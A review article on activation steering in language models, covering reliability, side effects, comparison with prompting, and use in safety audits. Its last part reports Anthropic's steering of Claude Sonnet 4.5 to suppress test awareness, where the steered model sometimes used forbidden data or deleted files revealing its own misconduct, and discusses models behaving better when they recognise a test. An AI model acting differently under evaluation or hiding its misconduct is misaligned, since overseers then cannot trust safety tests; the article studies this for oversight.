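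which divides the squared length of the vector by the total variance within the two groups. In the earlier formality example, $v = (2, -1)$ has a squared length of 5 and each group has a total variance of 1, so the ratio is 2.5. Across combinations of dataset and layer, its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. The ratio's correlation remained 0.74 after the researchers removed differences between datasets, and also after they removed differences between layers.

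This is good evidence that the predictors work beyond Llama 2, but only for the average effect. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure how many questions moved the wrong way, and they tested only multiple-choice answers.

They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. In these, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. They infer that steering fails when the training pairs don't recover the right direction. Braun's explanation is that, for some behaviours, no single direction is right for all inputs. The artificial data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they were built with a single true direction. Better training pairs would help if the first explanation is right, but the second calls for a method that adds different vectors to different inputs. Both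 studies rely on correlations, so a third factor could affect both separation and steerability.

### From one model to another

Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a correlation of 0.77. They found similar agreement when they added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and they conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But the correlation measures how similarly the models rank the behaviours, so one model could still respond much more weakly than another to steering on all of them.

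In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between models in how well the methods worked. They did not test the contrastive steering vector that Tan and Braun studied, so the results do not apply to every steering method.

The first method, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with the one an earlier layer would give and favours tokens whose probability has risen most in between. It does not add a vector. The idea is that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually, in the later layers. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models, measuring the share of TruthfulQA questions for which each model preferred the correct answer. The share rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The original Llama 7B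 improved from 26 to 32 per cent, but Qwen 2 72B fell from 44 to 39. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers became probable at the same layer, so comparing layers could not distinguish them.

The other two methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt. One adds a function vector to the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. The other method takes the whole activation at one layer of such a prompt, called a task vector, and substitutes it for the activation in a prompt without examples. The researchers tested both methods on 11 simple word tasks, such as naming antonyms or the capitals of countries. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the steered model reached a given fraction of its accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

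| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90 per cent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These are best-case figures, because they use the best layer for each combination, and that layer varied widely between models and tasks. The number of heads needed also varied widely. For naming capitals, the function vector in Mistral 7B v0.3 had no effect until it used 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or the type of attention, but found no pattern.

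### Larger models and reasoning models

Model size does not affect steering consistently. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the effect shrinks as the models grow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the average effect in the Pythia family more than tripled between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, although it levelled off after 2.8 billion. The two studies steered towards different things in different kinds of model, so neither trend can safely be extended to much larger commercial models.

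The effect of steering on written reasoning also depends on the test data. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models acknowledge in their reasoning that they had used a cue in the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the rate of acknowledgement by 0.26 on MMLU's general knowledge questions, but by only 0.10 on BBH's reasoning tasks and 0.06 on GPQA's difficult science questions. Within GPQA, the effect also depended strongly on the type of cue. The method of building the vector made no clear difference, which agrees with Braun's results for the seven kinds of prompt.

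How specific the target is may also matter. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), stronger steering improved results most clearly for broad targets, while the gains for more specific targets were smaller and less consistent.

### Attempts to make steering more reliable

One approach is to choose the training examples more carefully. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) builds vectors for mathematical reasoning from a filtered set of correct and incorrect solutions, and attributes its gains mainly to this filtering rather than to having more examples. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) filters the points in a reasoning text at which it records activations. It also removes four directions that carry the problem's content, so that the vector represents the way of reasoning rather than the subject.

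Filtering can make a vector look more reliable than it is. If we drop the third pair in the example with three differences, $v$ becomes (3, 0) and the agreement rises from 0.30 to 0.95. The effects on the three questions are now 9, 9 and −9. The average has tripled, but one question still moves the wrong way, and by more than before. The test questions must therefore include the kinds of input that the filter removed.

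Braun's thesis recommends methods that can do more than add one constant vector. The conditional and token-dependent methods described earlier qualify, since they can at least withhold the vector from some inputs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found that interventions trained by optimisation tended to balance the intended effect against side effects better than those computed directly from activations. Trained methods are therefore worth trying, but a better average balance does not imply that steering will have the opposite effect on fewer inputs.

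### What to ask of a steering result

To judge whether a steering vector is reliable, a reader first needs the distribution of its effects across individual inputs. A histogram would show whether the effects form two clusters, and splitting it by answer format would show whether the format causes them. For free text, measuring the effect on each input requires scoring steered and unsteered replies to the same prompt, preferably several of each, because replies also vary by chance.

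Studies that report the share of inputs steered the wrong way should also report how many inputs they tested. If a third of 500 questions are steered the wrong way, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 50 questions, the number Panickssery and colleagues used per behaviour, it is about 13 points. It also helps to know how many answers actually changed in each direction, and how a random vector of the same length affects the same inputs.

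A test of how reliably a steering vector works should include system prompts and user instructions that the researcher did not use to build the vector, some of which should work against the behaviour. It should cover models from several families, with the layer and strength chosen separately for each model on data not used in the test. The results should include the models in which steering failed. *SteerCheck* (2026) goes further by registering its criteria before the experiment. It reports the checks that its steering vectors failed and the effects that appeared only in some models.

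## Side effects of steering, and the comparison with prompting

A steering vector can produce the intended behaviour on nearly every input and still be a poor choice, because it may also make the model repeat itself, fail at arithmetic or change its behaviour in other unintended ways. Prompting can have side effects too. An operator therefore needs to know how severe a vector's side effects are, and whether a few sentences in the prompt would achieve the same result with milder ones.

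### What steering damages

Loss of fluency is the easiest side effect to notice, but short tests can miss it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. When they added a constant vector, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 per cent to about 18 per cent by turn nine. On single questions, strong steering lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

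Steering can also lower a model's general capabilities. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Llama-3.1-8B solved 75.2 per cent of GSM8K's school maths problems without steering. With a difference-of-means vector added to the residual stream, it solved an average of 14.0 per cent across four target behaviours. A model steered through its attention layers generated the claim that "the cost of the pizza is not provided", although the prompt stated the price. These cases are extreme because the researchers chose the strength that produced the most of each target behaviour and only then measured the damage. Raj, who limited the benchmark losses in advance, found many settings that changed behaviour while lowering scores by a few points.

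Steering may also change other behaviours, even when the text stays fluent and benchmark scores don't drop. Making a model more concise, for instance, can make it seem less expert. Steering towards harmless traits can also change how readily a model refuses harmful requests.

A common explanation for steering's side effects is that concepts overlap inside the model. In an early case, Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) tried to reduce social biases by steering sparse autoencoder features. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites it among the evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally alter others.

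Such overlap can occasionally help. Some weak interventions raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, above the unsteered model's. Reversing the vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vectors' direction rather than on a slight disturbance to the model in general.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Researchers usually check for only a few side effects that they already suspect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed list of 67 behaviours, ranging from concision and thoroughness to the detection of harmful intent. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the vectors that reliably affected the behaviour each was meant to change. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

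They tested each vector on 96 prompts from six settings, such as coding and emotional support, at five strengths and with four replies per strength. A separate language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering towards behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the average slope of $j$'s score as the strength of $i$'s vector increases, and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths tested. The researchers set this range so that the text did not degenerate. Their results therefore leave out the gross damage that stronger steering causes.

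After a statistical correction for testing thousands of pairs, about a third of all pairs interacted in Gemma-3-4B and about half did in the other two models. On average, a vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, less than a tenth of the scale's range, but in the two larger models the strongest tenth exceeded 0.76 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

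One pattern, ranging from terse replies to elaborate ones with more initiative and deeper explanations, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in these effects. Reply length explains at most 19 per cent of the measured effects, so the pattern is not just a difference in length. An operator who steers towards almost any style should expect replies to become somewhat more elaborate or terser. But roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed this pattern, so checking only for elaborate or terse replies is not enough.

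### Why the effects are asymmetric

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

The reason is that steering towards a behaviour and detecting it involve different directions, as Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of the two also suggests. Let $v_i$ be the vector for behaviour $i$ and let $r_j$ be a linear probe that predicts the score for behaviour $j$ from the activations at a later layer. If a matrix $W$ describes how a change at the steered layer reaches that later layer, the expected side effect is

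$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot W v_i$$

Exchanging $i$ and $j$ brings in a different vector and a different probe, so the result can change sign. Suppose that $W$ leaves vectors unchanged and that the two behaviours have these directions:

| Behaviour | Steering vector $v$ | Probe $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each vector raises the behaviour it targets by 1. Steering towards thoroughness also raises the disclosure of uncertainty by $(1, 0) \cdot (1, 1) = 1$, but steering towards disclosure lowers thoroughness by 1, since $(0, 1) \cdot (1, -1) = -1$.

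Researchers often use the cosine similarity between two vectors to guess whether steering with one will affect the other's behaviour. The two vectors here are at right angles, so their similarity is zero, which would suggest no interaction. But any such measure has the same value whichever vector is used for steering, so it must be wrong about one of the effects when they have opposite signs. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 per cent. A low similarity therefore does not guarantee that steering will leave another behaviour unchanged.

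### How well forecasts work

The formula can also forecast side effects before steering. Ong and colleagues estimated $W$ and the probes from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, whereas measuring all the effects directly had taken about 128,000 steered replies. They then compared the forecasts with the measured effects for held-out behaviours.

The average rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the model and on whether the new behaviour was the one steered or the one measured. Plain cosine similarity reached 0.14 to 0.28. Two measurements of the same effects on different prompts correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9, so the forecasts missed most of the predictable variation. They were better at telling whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. For the tenth of effects they ranked as largest, they got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to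 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign.

Some behaviours respond to almost any vector, and a simpler rule based on behaviours' average responses to other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did. However, learning those averages requires steering the model many times.

The paper's description of side effects as "remarkably forecastable" seems too strong. The correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect well. Replacing the estimate from $W$ with the activation change that steering actually produced improved the forecasts little, so the probes probably limit accuracy more than the estimate does. The scores are also uncertain. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of 15 main behaviours. Operators can use the forecasts to decide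 which side effects to test first, but not as a replacement for the tests.

### AxBench

Wehner and colleagues judged that steering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared the three approaches on 500 concepts taken from a public list of sparse autoencoder features. But its finding, as Herbster and colleagues summarise it, was that simple prompts outperform steering. According to the AxBench paper's subtitle, even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders.

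In AxBench, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction and bring a given concept into its reply. A judge model gives the reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or zero if any of them is zero. A fluent reply that expresses the concept clearly but only touches on the question has $C = 2$, $I = 1$ and $F = 2$, which gives 1.5. If it ignores the question, it scores zero however well it expresses the concept. This rule penalises crude steering, but it cannot register a loss of mathematical ability or an increase in bias.

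Five people each rated 30 steered replies to check the judge. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and theirs correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as good as a human rater, although people agree only moderately on these scores.

Newer methods have overtaken prompting on AxBench's measure. One is Heyman and Vandeputte's token-dependent steering, applied at every layer. In an English-language test from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, it raised the overall score by 0.95 points in Gemma-2-2B and 1.18 in Gemma-2-9B, while prompting raised it by 0.84 and 1.03. The method relies partly on prompting, because it learns to reproduce the activations of a prompted model. It also needs enough training examples to beat prompting. In a separate test with 24 training texts per concept instead of 144, prompting was ahead, 0.79 to 0.63 in the smaller model and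 1.06 to 0.91 in the larger.

### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, published in October 2026, tests whether steering still compares well when researchers count more of its side effects. Its benchmark, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen steer activations, two use prompts, and two fine-tune the model. The main prompting method has another language model write a short instruction for each concept and puts it before the question. The simpler one inserts each concept's description into a fixed sentence.

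There are 15 metrics. One measures how strongly replies express the concept, and eleven measure side effects:

- relevance and fluency
- language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and strict instruction following
- truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, and the handling of harmful and of harmless requests

The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on the choice of examples.

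The researchers combine the eleven side effects into one number for each strength $\alpha$:

$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$, arranged so that higher is better, and $s_j$ is the metric's range. A value of 0.1 means that scores fall by an average of 10% of the metric's range.

They tested each adjustable method at many strengths. On both models, no steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting method without causing larger combined side effects. Token-dependent steering at every layer came closest to doing so. At the strength with its best AxBench score, it raised concept expression, scored from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For most methods, side effects grew along with the intended effect.

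This result means that no steering method beats prompting on both counts at once, though some may beat it on one. Someone who needs a concept expressed more strongly than the main prompt achieves might accept the extra damage from steering, but a blunter prompt is worth trying first. In the English-language test with Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence raised concept expression by 1.45 points, slightly more than token-dependent steering (1.41) and much more than the main prompt (1.08). However, it reduced relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for steering and 0.04 for the main prompt.

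Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the overall score less than the main prompt in both models, by 0.80 and 0.69 points. In *Don't Lose Focus*, training Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on the target behaviours lowered its GSM8K score from 75.2 to 29.0 per cent.

The conclusion could depend on giving all eleven side effects equal weight, so the researchers drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some other method beat the main prompt on both concept expression and combined side effects. When all sets were equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2 per cent of draws for either model. When the sampling favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, it happened in 11 per cent of draws for the smaller model and 8 per cent for the larger. An operator who cares only about mathematics and fluency, for example, should compare the methods on those two metrics.

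### Steering in other languages

SteerScope also tests whether interventions built with English examples work on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes in Gemma-2-2B's scores, in points on the 0-to-2 scale, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. In each cell, the first figure is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages. HyperSteer is one of the methods that generate a vector from a description.

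| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Token-dependent steering, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

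In the other languages, the concepts appeared about as strongly as in English, but the replies often got worse. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. With the difference of means, both losses were more than twice as large as in English. Someone who tested only whether the concept appears would wrongly conclude that the vector works as well in the other languages as in English.

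Results were better in the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, where the difference of means kept 88 per cent of its improvement in the overall score, compared with 46 per cent in the smaller model. Token-dependent steering and the main prompt both kept about 95 per cent. Relevance still fell further in the other languages for nearly every method.

### Limits of the comparison

Both models in SteerScope belong to the Gemma 2 family, which is more than two years old, and newer models may respond differently to both prompts and steering. Methods that steer at one layer always used layer 20, which is about halfway through the larger model but 77 per cent of the way through the smaller one. Earlier sweeps mostly found the best layers closer to the middle, so the smaller model's results may understate what single-layer steering can do. This concern does not apply to the methods that act at several layers.

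The scores for concept expression, relevance and fluency all come from one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The language tests are also biased in favour of steering, because the researchers chose each steering method's strength by its average score on the English evaluation prompts, whereas the prompting methods had no strength to adjust.

The task suits prompting because the model has to bring up a concept that somebody has already described in words, and nothing else in the prompt opposes the request. The results are weaker evidence about traits that are hard to describe, or about cases where the model should resist its instructions.

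### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to conceal its own mistakes, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to be dismissive towards people in distress. They then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. They attribute much of steering's poor results in earlier comparisons to badly chosen training data and layers.

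Besides a constant vector, they tested two methods that leave some tokens alone. Let $\hat{v}$ be the steering direction scaled to length 1 and $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$ a token's score along it. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest replies supplies a threshold $m$. Tokens at or above the threshold stay as they are. Below it, the target method clamps every token to the same score $s$, while the mirror method moves each token in proportion to its distance from the threshold:

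$$h' = h + 2\beta(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

With $m = 2$, $s = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, both methods move a token at −1 by 6. A token at 1.5, just below the threshold, moves by 3.5 with the target method but only by 1 with the mirror method.

The table shows honesty and compassion under the harmful system prompts, judged on a scale from 0 to 100, and MMLU accuracy in per cent. When instructed by system prompt to be honest or compassionate, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

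| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Constant vector | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target method | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Herbster and colleagues claim in their abstract that both selective methods preserve general capabilities better than a constant vector. For honesty in Llama, this holds only for the mirror method. The target method lost about 16 points on MMLU, more than the constant vector did. The researchers explain that many neutral tokens in Llama fall below the honesty threshold, so the target method steers text that needs no correction. It also moves those tokens' activations a long way, since the target lay 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies, measured on activations averaged over whole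 replies.

The mirror method changed MMLU scores by no more than about three points, but it restored the least honesty. In Qwen3.6-27B it raised honesty from 31 to only 54, while the constant vector raised it to 80. This gentler method therefore did not remove the trade-off between honesty and MMLU performance. It came much closer to removing the trade-off for compassion, where it scored 71 with almost no loss on MMLU.

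Most of the restored honesty depended on steering the prompt as well as the reply. When the researchers steered only the reply, honesty in Llama reached 38 to 42, depending on the method. They suspect that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the harmful instruction before the model starts to write. The results show that steering can counter a harmful prompt, but the researchers did not test whether an opposing instruction in the prompt would have worked as well.

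### Keeping attention on the relevant tokens

*Don't Lose Focus* traces some of the lost capability to attention. To decide how much attention to pay to an earlier token, the model compares a query vector $q$ from the current token with a key vector $k$ from the earlier one. (These keys belong to attention and are not the MLP keys that ROME uses.) Some methods steer by adding a vector $\lambda r$ to the queries. For two earlier tokens $a$ and $b$, this changes the gap between their attention scores by

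$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r \cdot (k_a - k_b)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Attention depends only on such gaps, so steering redirects it whenever the keys differ along $r$. This is harmful if attention moves away from the few tokens the model needs, such as the price of the pizza. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80 per cent of the attention.

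Preventing every change in attention would also prevent steering. Removing the directions that accounted for just 20 per cent of the variation among keys largely eliminated the intended effect. The researchers' method, key-orthogonal projection, removes only the parts of $r$ that shift attention between important and unimportant tokens.

Suppose two important tokens have the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), and an unimportant one has the key (0, 0), with $r = (-1, 1)$. Ignoring the factor $\lambda/\sqrt{d}$, steering changes their scores by −1, −3 and 0, which shifts attention from both important tokens to the unimportant one. The important tokens' keys differ from (0, 0) mainly in the first entry. Removing that entry from $r$ leaves (0, 1), which changes the scores by 1, −1 and 0. Steering still shifts attention from the second important token to the first, but their average score no longer falls.

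In practice, the method estimates these differences from a sample of ordinary tasks and adjusts the vectors in the 20 per cent of attention heads most at risk. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model rated corrigibility from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages.

| Method | Corrigibility | Truthful and informative | ARC (science) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
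| Difference of means, residual stream | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with projection | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

The projection kept nearly all of the intended effect and recovered most of the lost capability, although the GSM8K score remained almost nine points below that of the unsteered model. In another experiment on the most affected heads, the part of the vector that the projection removes caused most of the damage, while the part it keeps produced most of the steering. This supports the attention-based explanation, at least for steering that acts on queries. The same correction does not directly apply to a vector added to the residual stream, because that vector changes queries, keys and MLP outputs together.

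The projection also helped in longer texts. The researchers steered the model to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched for a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens. It found the fact 97.8 per cent of the time without steering, 72.6 per cent with query steering and 88.2 per cent with the projection. They made the steering vector from a one-sentence instruction to use quotation marks, but they don't report how well that instruction works on its own. Their main comparison doesn't include prompting either. The projection results are therefore good evidence against the claim that steering must ruin other abilities, but they don't address SteerScope's comparison with prompting.

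### When steering is still worth using

The evidence favours starting with a prompt when an operator can describe the behaviour in a sentence. Prompting needs no training examples, and in SteerScope it gave the best balance between the intended effect and side effects. Any comparison with steering should use settings that produce the behaviour equally strongly, because a weak vector will look harmless next to a strong prompt.

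The case for steering is stronger when the operator cannot rely on the prompt, as in Herbster and colleagues' experiments with harmful system prompts. Steering also suits uses that need fine control over the strength of a behaviour, because a prompt has no numerical setting for strength. It adds negligible overhead. In Llama-3.3-70B, generating a token took about 61 milliseconds with or without steering, and a steering vector takes up no space in the prompt.

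In these cases, trained or selective methods have performed better than a constant difference-of-means vector, provided there are enough examples to train them. The operator should test the chosen setting in long conversations, in every language the users speak, on tasks that depend on details in the prompt, and on the behaviours that almost any vector changes.

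## Steering as a tool for oversight and training

A steering vector with bad side effects can still be useful in an experiment, because no user talks to the steered model. Developers can steer a copy of a model during training to influence what it learns, or during a safety test to find out why it behaves well. The best-documented uses on commercial models are tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude models before release. Most other evidence comes from research on smaller, open models.

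### Keeping a trait out during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as a side effect. For example, training a model on friendly customer-service replies might also make it more sycophantic. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors to detect and counter such changes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, and an automatic procedure can produce it from a written description of the trait.

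The vector can first help to check the training data. Let $\hat{v}$ be the vector scaled to length 1, $y_i$ the reply to request $x_i$ in the training data, and $y_i'$ the reply that the model would have written itself. The average difference along the trait is

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\big]\cdot\hat{v}$$

where $h$ is the average activation over a reply. A large positive value warns that training will probably push the model towards the trait, and the developer can remove the examples that contribute most. Comparing each reply with the model's own matters because some requests produce high scores whatever the answer.

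If the developer wants to keep the data, they can steer during fine-tuning. The program adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait throughout training and stops adding it afterwards. To see why this helps, suppose that the data favour a score of 4 along the trait and that the model starts at 0. Without steering, training changes the weights until they supply all 4. If the program adds $\alpha = 3$, the weights only have to supply

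$$w = 4 - \alpha = 1$$

and the finished model scores 1 once the vector is gone. With $\alpha = 4$ the weights would learn nothing of the trait, and with $\alpha = 6$ they would learn its opposite. The right strength therefore depends on the data.

A developer could instead fine-tune as usual and subtract the vector during use, which the textbook suggests as a way to correct unwanted changes. But then every reply is subject to the side effects of steering. Steering during training avoids this, although the weights may have adapted to the vector in other ways, so developers should still test the finished model's general abilities.

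Checking data requires a vector that detects the trait well, while preventing the model from learning the trait requires one that produces it. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for these two purposes usually differ. Even with a good vector, the method doesn't prevent training from teaching sycophancy through another direction or layer.

Later work built ten persona vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined them by vector arithmetic. This is stronger evidence for the method of making the vectors than for their use in training.

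### Training detectors on steered text

Companies also train classifiers to recognise toxic or sycophantic replies, but well-behaved models rarely produce the examples needed. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to write examples of toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They built each steering vector from 128 contrast pairs. They then replaced the bad examples in existing training data with steered text and fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a detector.

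For three of the four concepts, steered text produced a better detector than text from adversarial prompts. But only 41 of 136 steering configurations beat prompting, so one picked at random would probably have done worse than a prompt. Stronger steering made the replies less varied. For unfaithfulness in the smaller model, the detector worked best at a moderate strength, where the replies showed the fault clearly but were still coherent and varied. The harmonic mean of these three qualities predicted the detectors' performance more consistently across concepts than a score that ignored variety.

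An unreliable vector does limited harm here, because the developer can test the finished detector on the original test data before using it.

### Removing signs of a test from Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. During Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so ignoring the transcripts with such remarks would not solve the problem.

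Anthropic therefore steered the model before release, in what it believes was the first such internal audit of a frontier language model. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Some of the features that increased most on the safety tests were those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety. The researchers selected these four features, six related ones, and four vectors from contrast pairs such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted each vector at every token and repeated the tests.

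Some of the tests were honeypots, invented work situations that tempt the model to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence. The table shows how often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test and how often it took a harmful action. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, was not steered.

| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Harmful action, no steering | Harmful action, steered | Harmful action, Claude Sonnet 4 |
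|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often. Subtracting ten random autoencoder features affected these remarks less and led to no harmful actions, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the result.

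Anthropic also steered the model in 50 longer conversations with an automated auditor. In one, the model had to train a content filter and found user data marked "do not use". It left the data out without steering, but used it when Anthropic subtracted the feature for fake or suspicious content, while noting that this broke the rules. Across these conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading situations instead of pursuing harmful aims of its own.

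Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over its predecessors, and the honeypot results support this. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is demanding, since the older model might also have behaved worse if its own awareness of being tested had been suppressed. However, the honeypots closely resembled situations used in Sonnet 4.5's training, so its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar ones. The researchers also chose steering strengths by trial and error, so the 9 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

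### What a change, or no change, would show

If subtracting a vector turns a refusal into a harmful act, the refusal depended on something the steering disturbed, which may not be the model's recognition of a test. In one honeypot, the model could delete files that revealed its own misconduct. It refused without mentioning a test, but when steered it deleted the files without considering whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have silently recognised the test in the first run, but also that steering may have damaged its reasoning in the second.

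The vector may also carry several meanings. Anthropic thinks its vectors are unlikely to encode ethics, because the contrast pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. This argument is reasonable for the pair about fictional and real scenarios, but weaker for the feature for fake or suspicious content, which makes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Subtracting that feature could make the model less wary of real fraud as well as less likely to recognise invented situations.

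A later audit of Claude Opus 4.6 raised a similar question. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests. But it also considered that asking "is this a test?" might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would ask this in real use too. One could check this by subtracting the vector while the model responds to harmful requests that contain no sign of a test. If refusals fell just as much, subtracting the vector would be weakening refusal in general.

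When steering against test recognition doesn't change a model's behaviour, the behaviour may not depend on that recognition, or the steering may have failed to suppress it. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced remarks about being tested but seemed to have little effect on unspoken awareness. There may also have been little awareness to suppress in the financial crimes test, where Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10 per cent of cases.

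A negative audit result is more informative if the method has already exposed a known fault in another model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a research project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. The researchers know how these models behave outside a test, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour. However, a difference that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

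### Whether the effect belongs to the named direction

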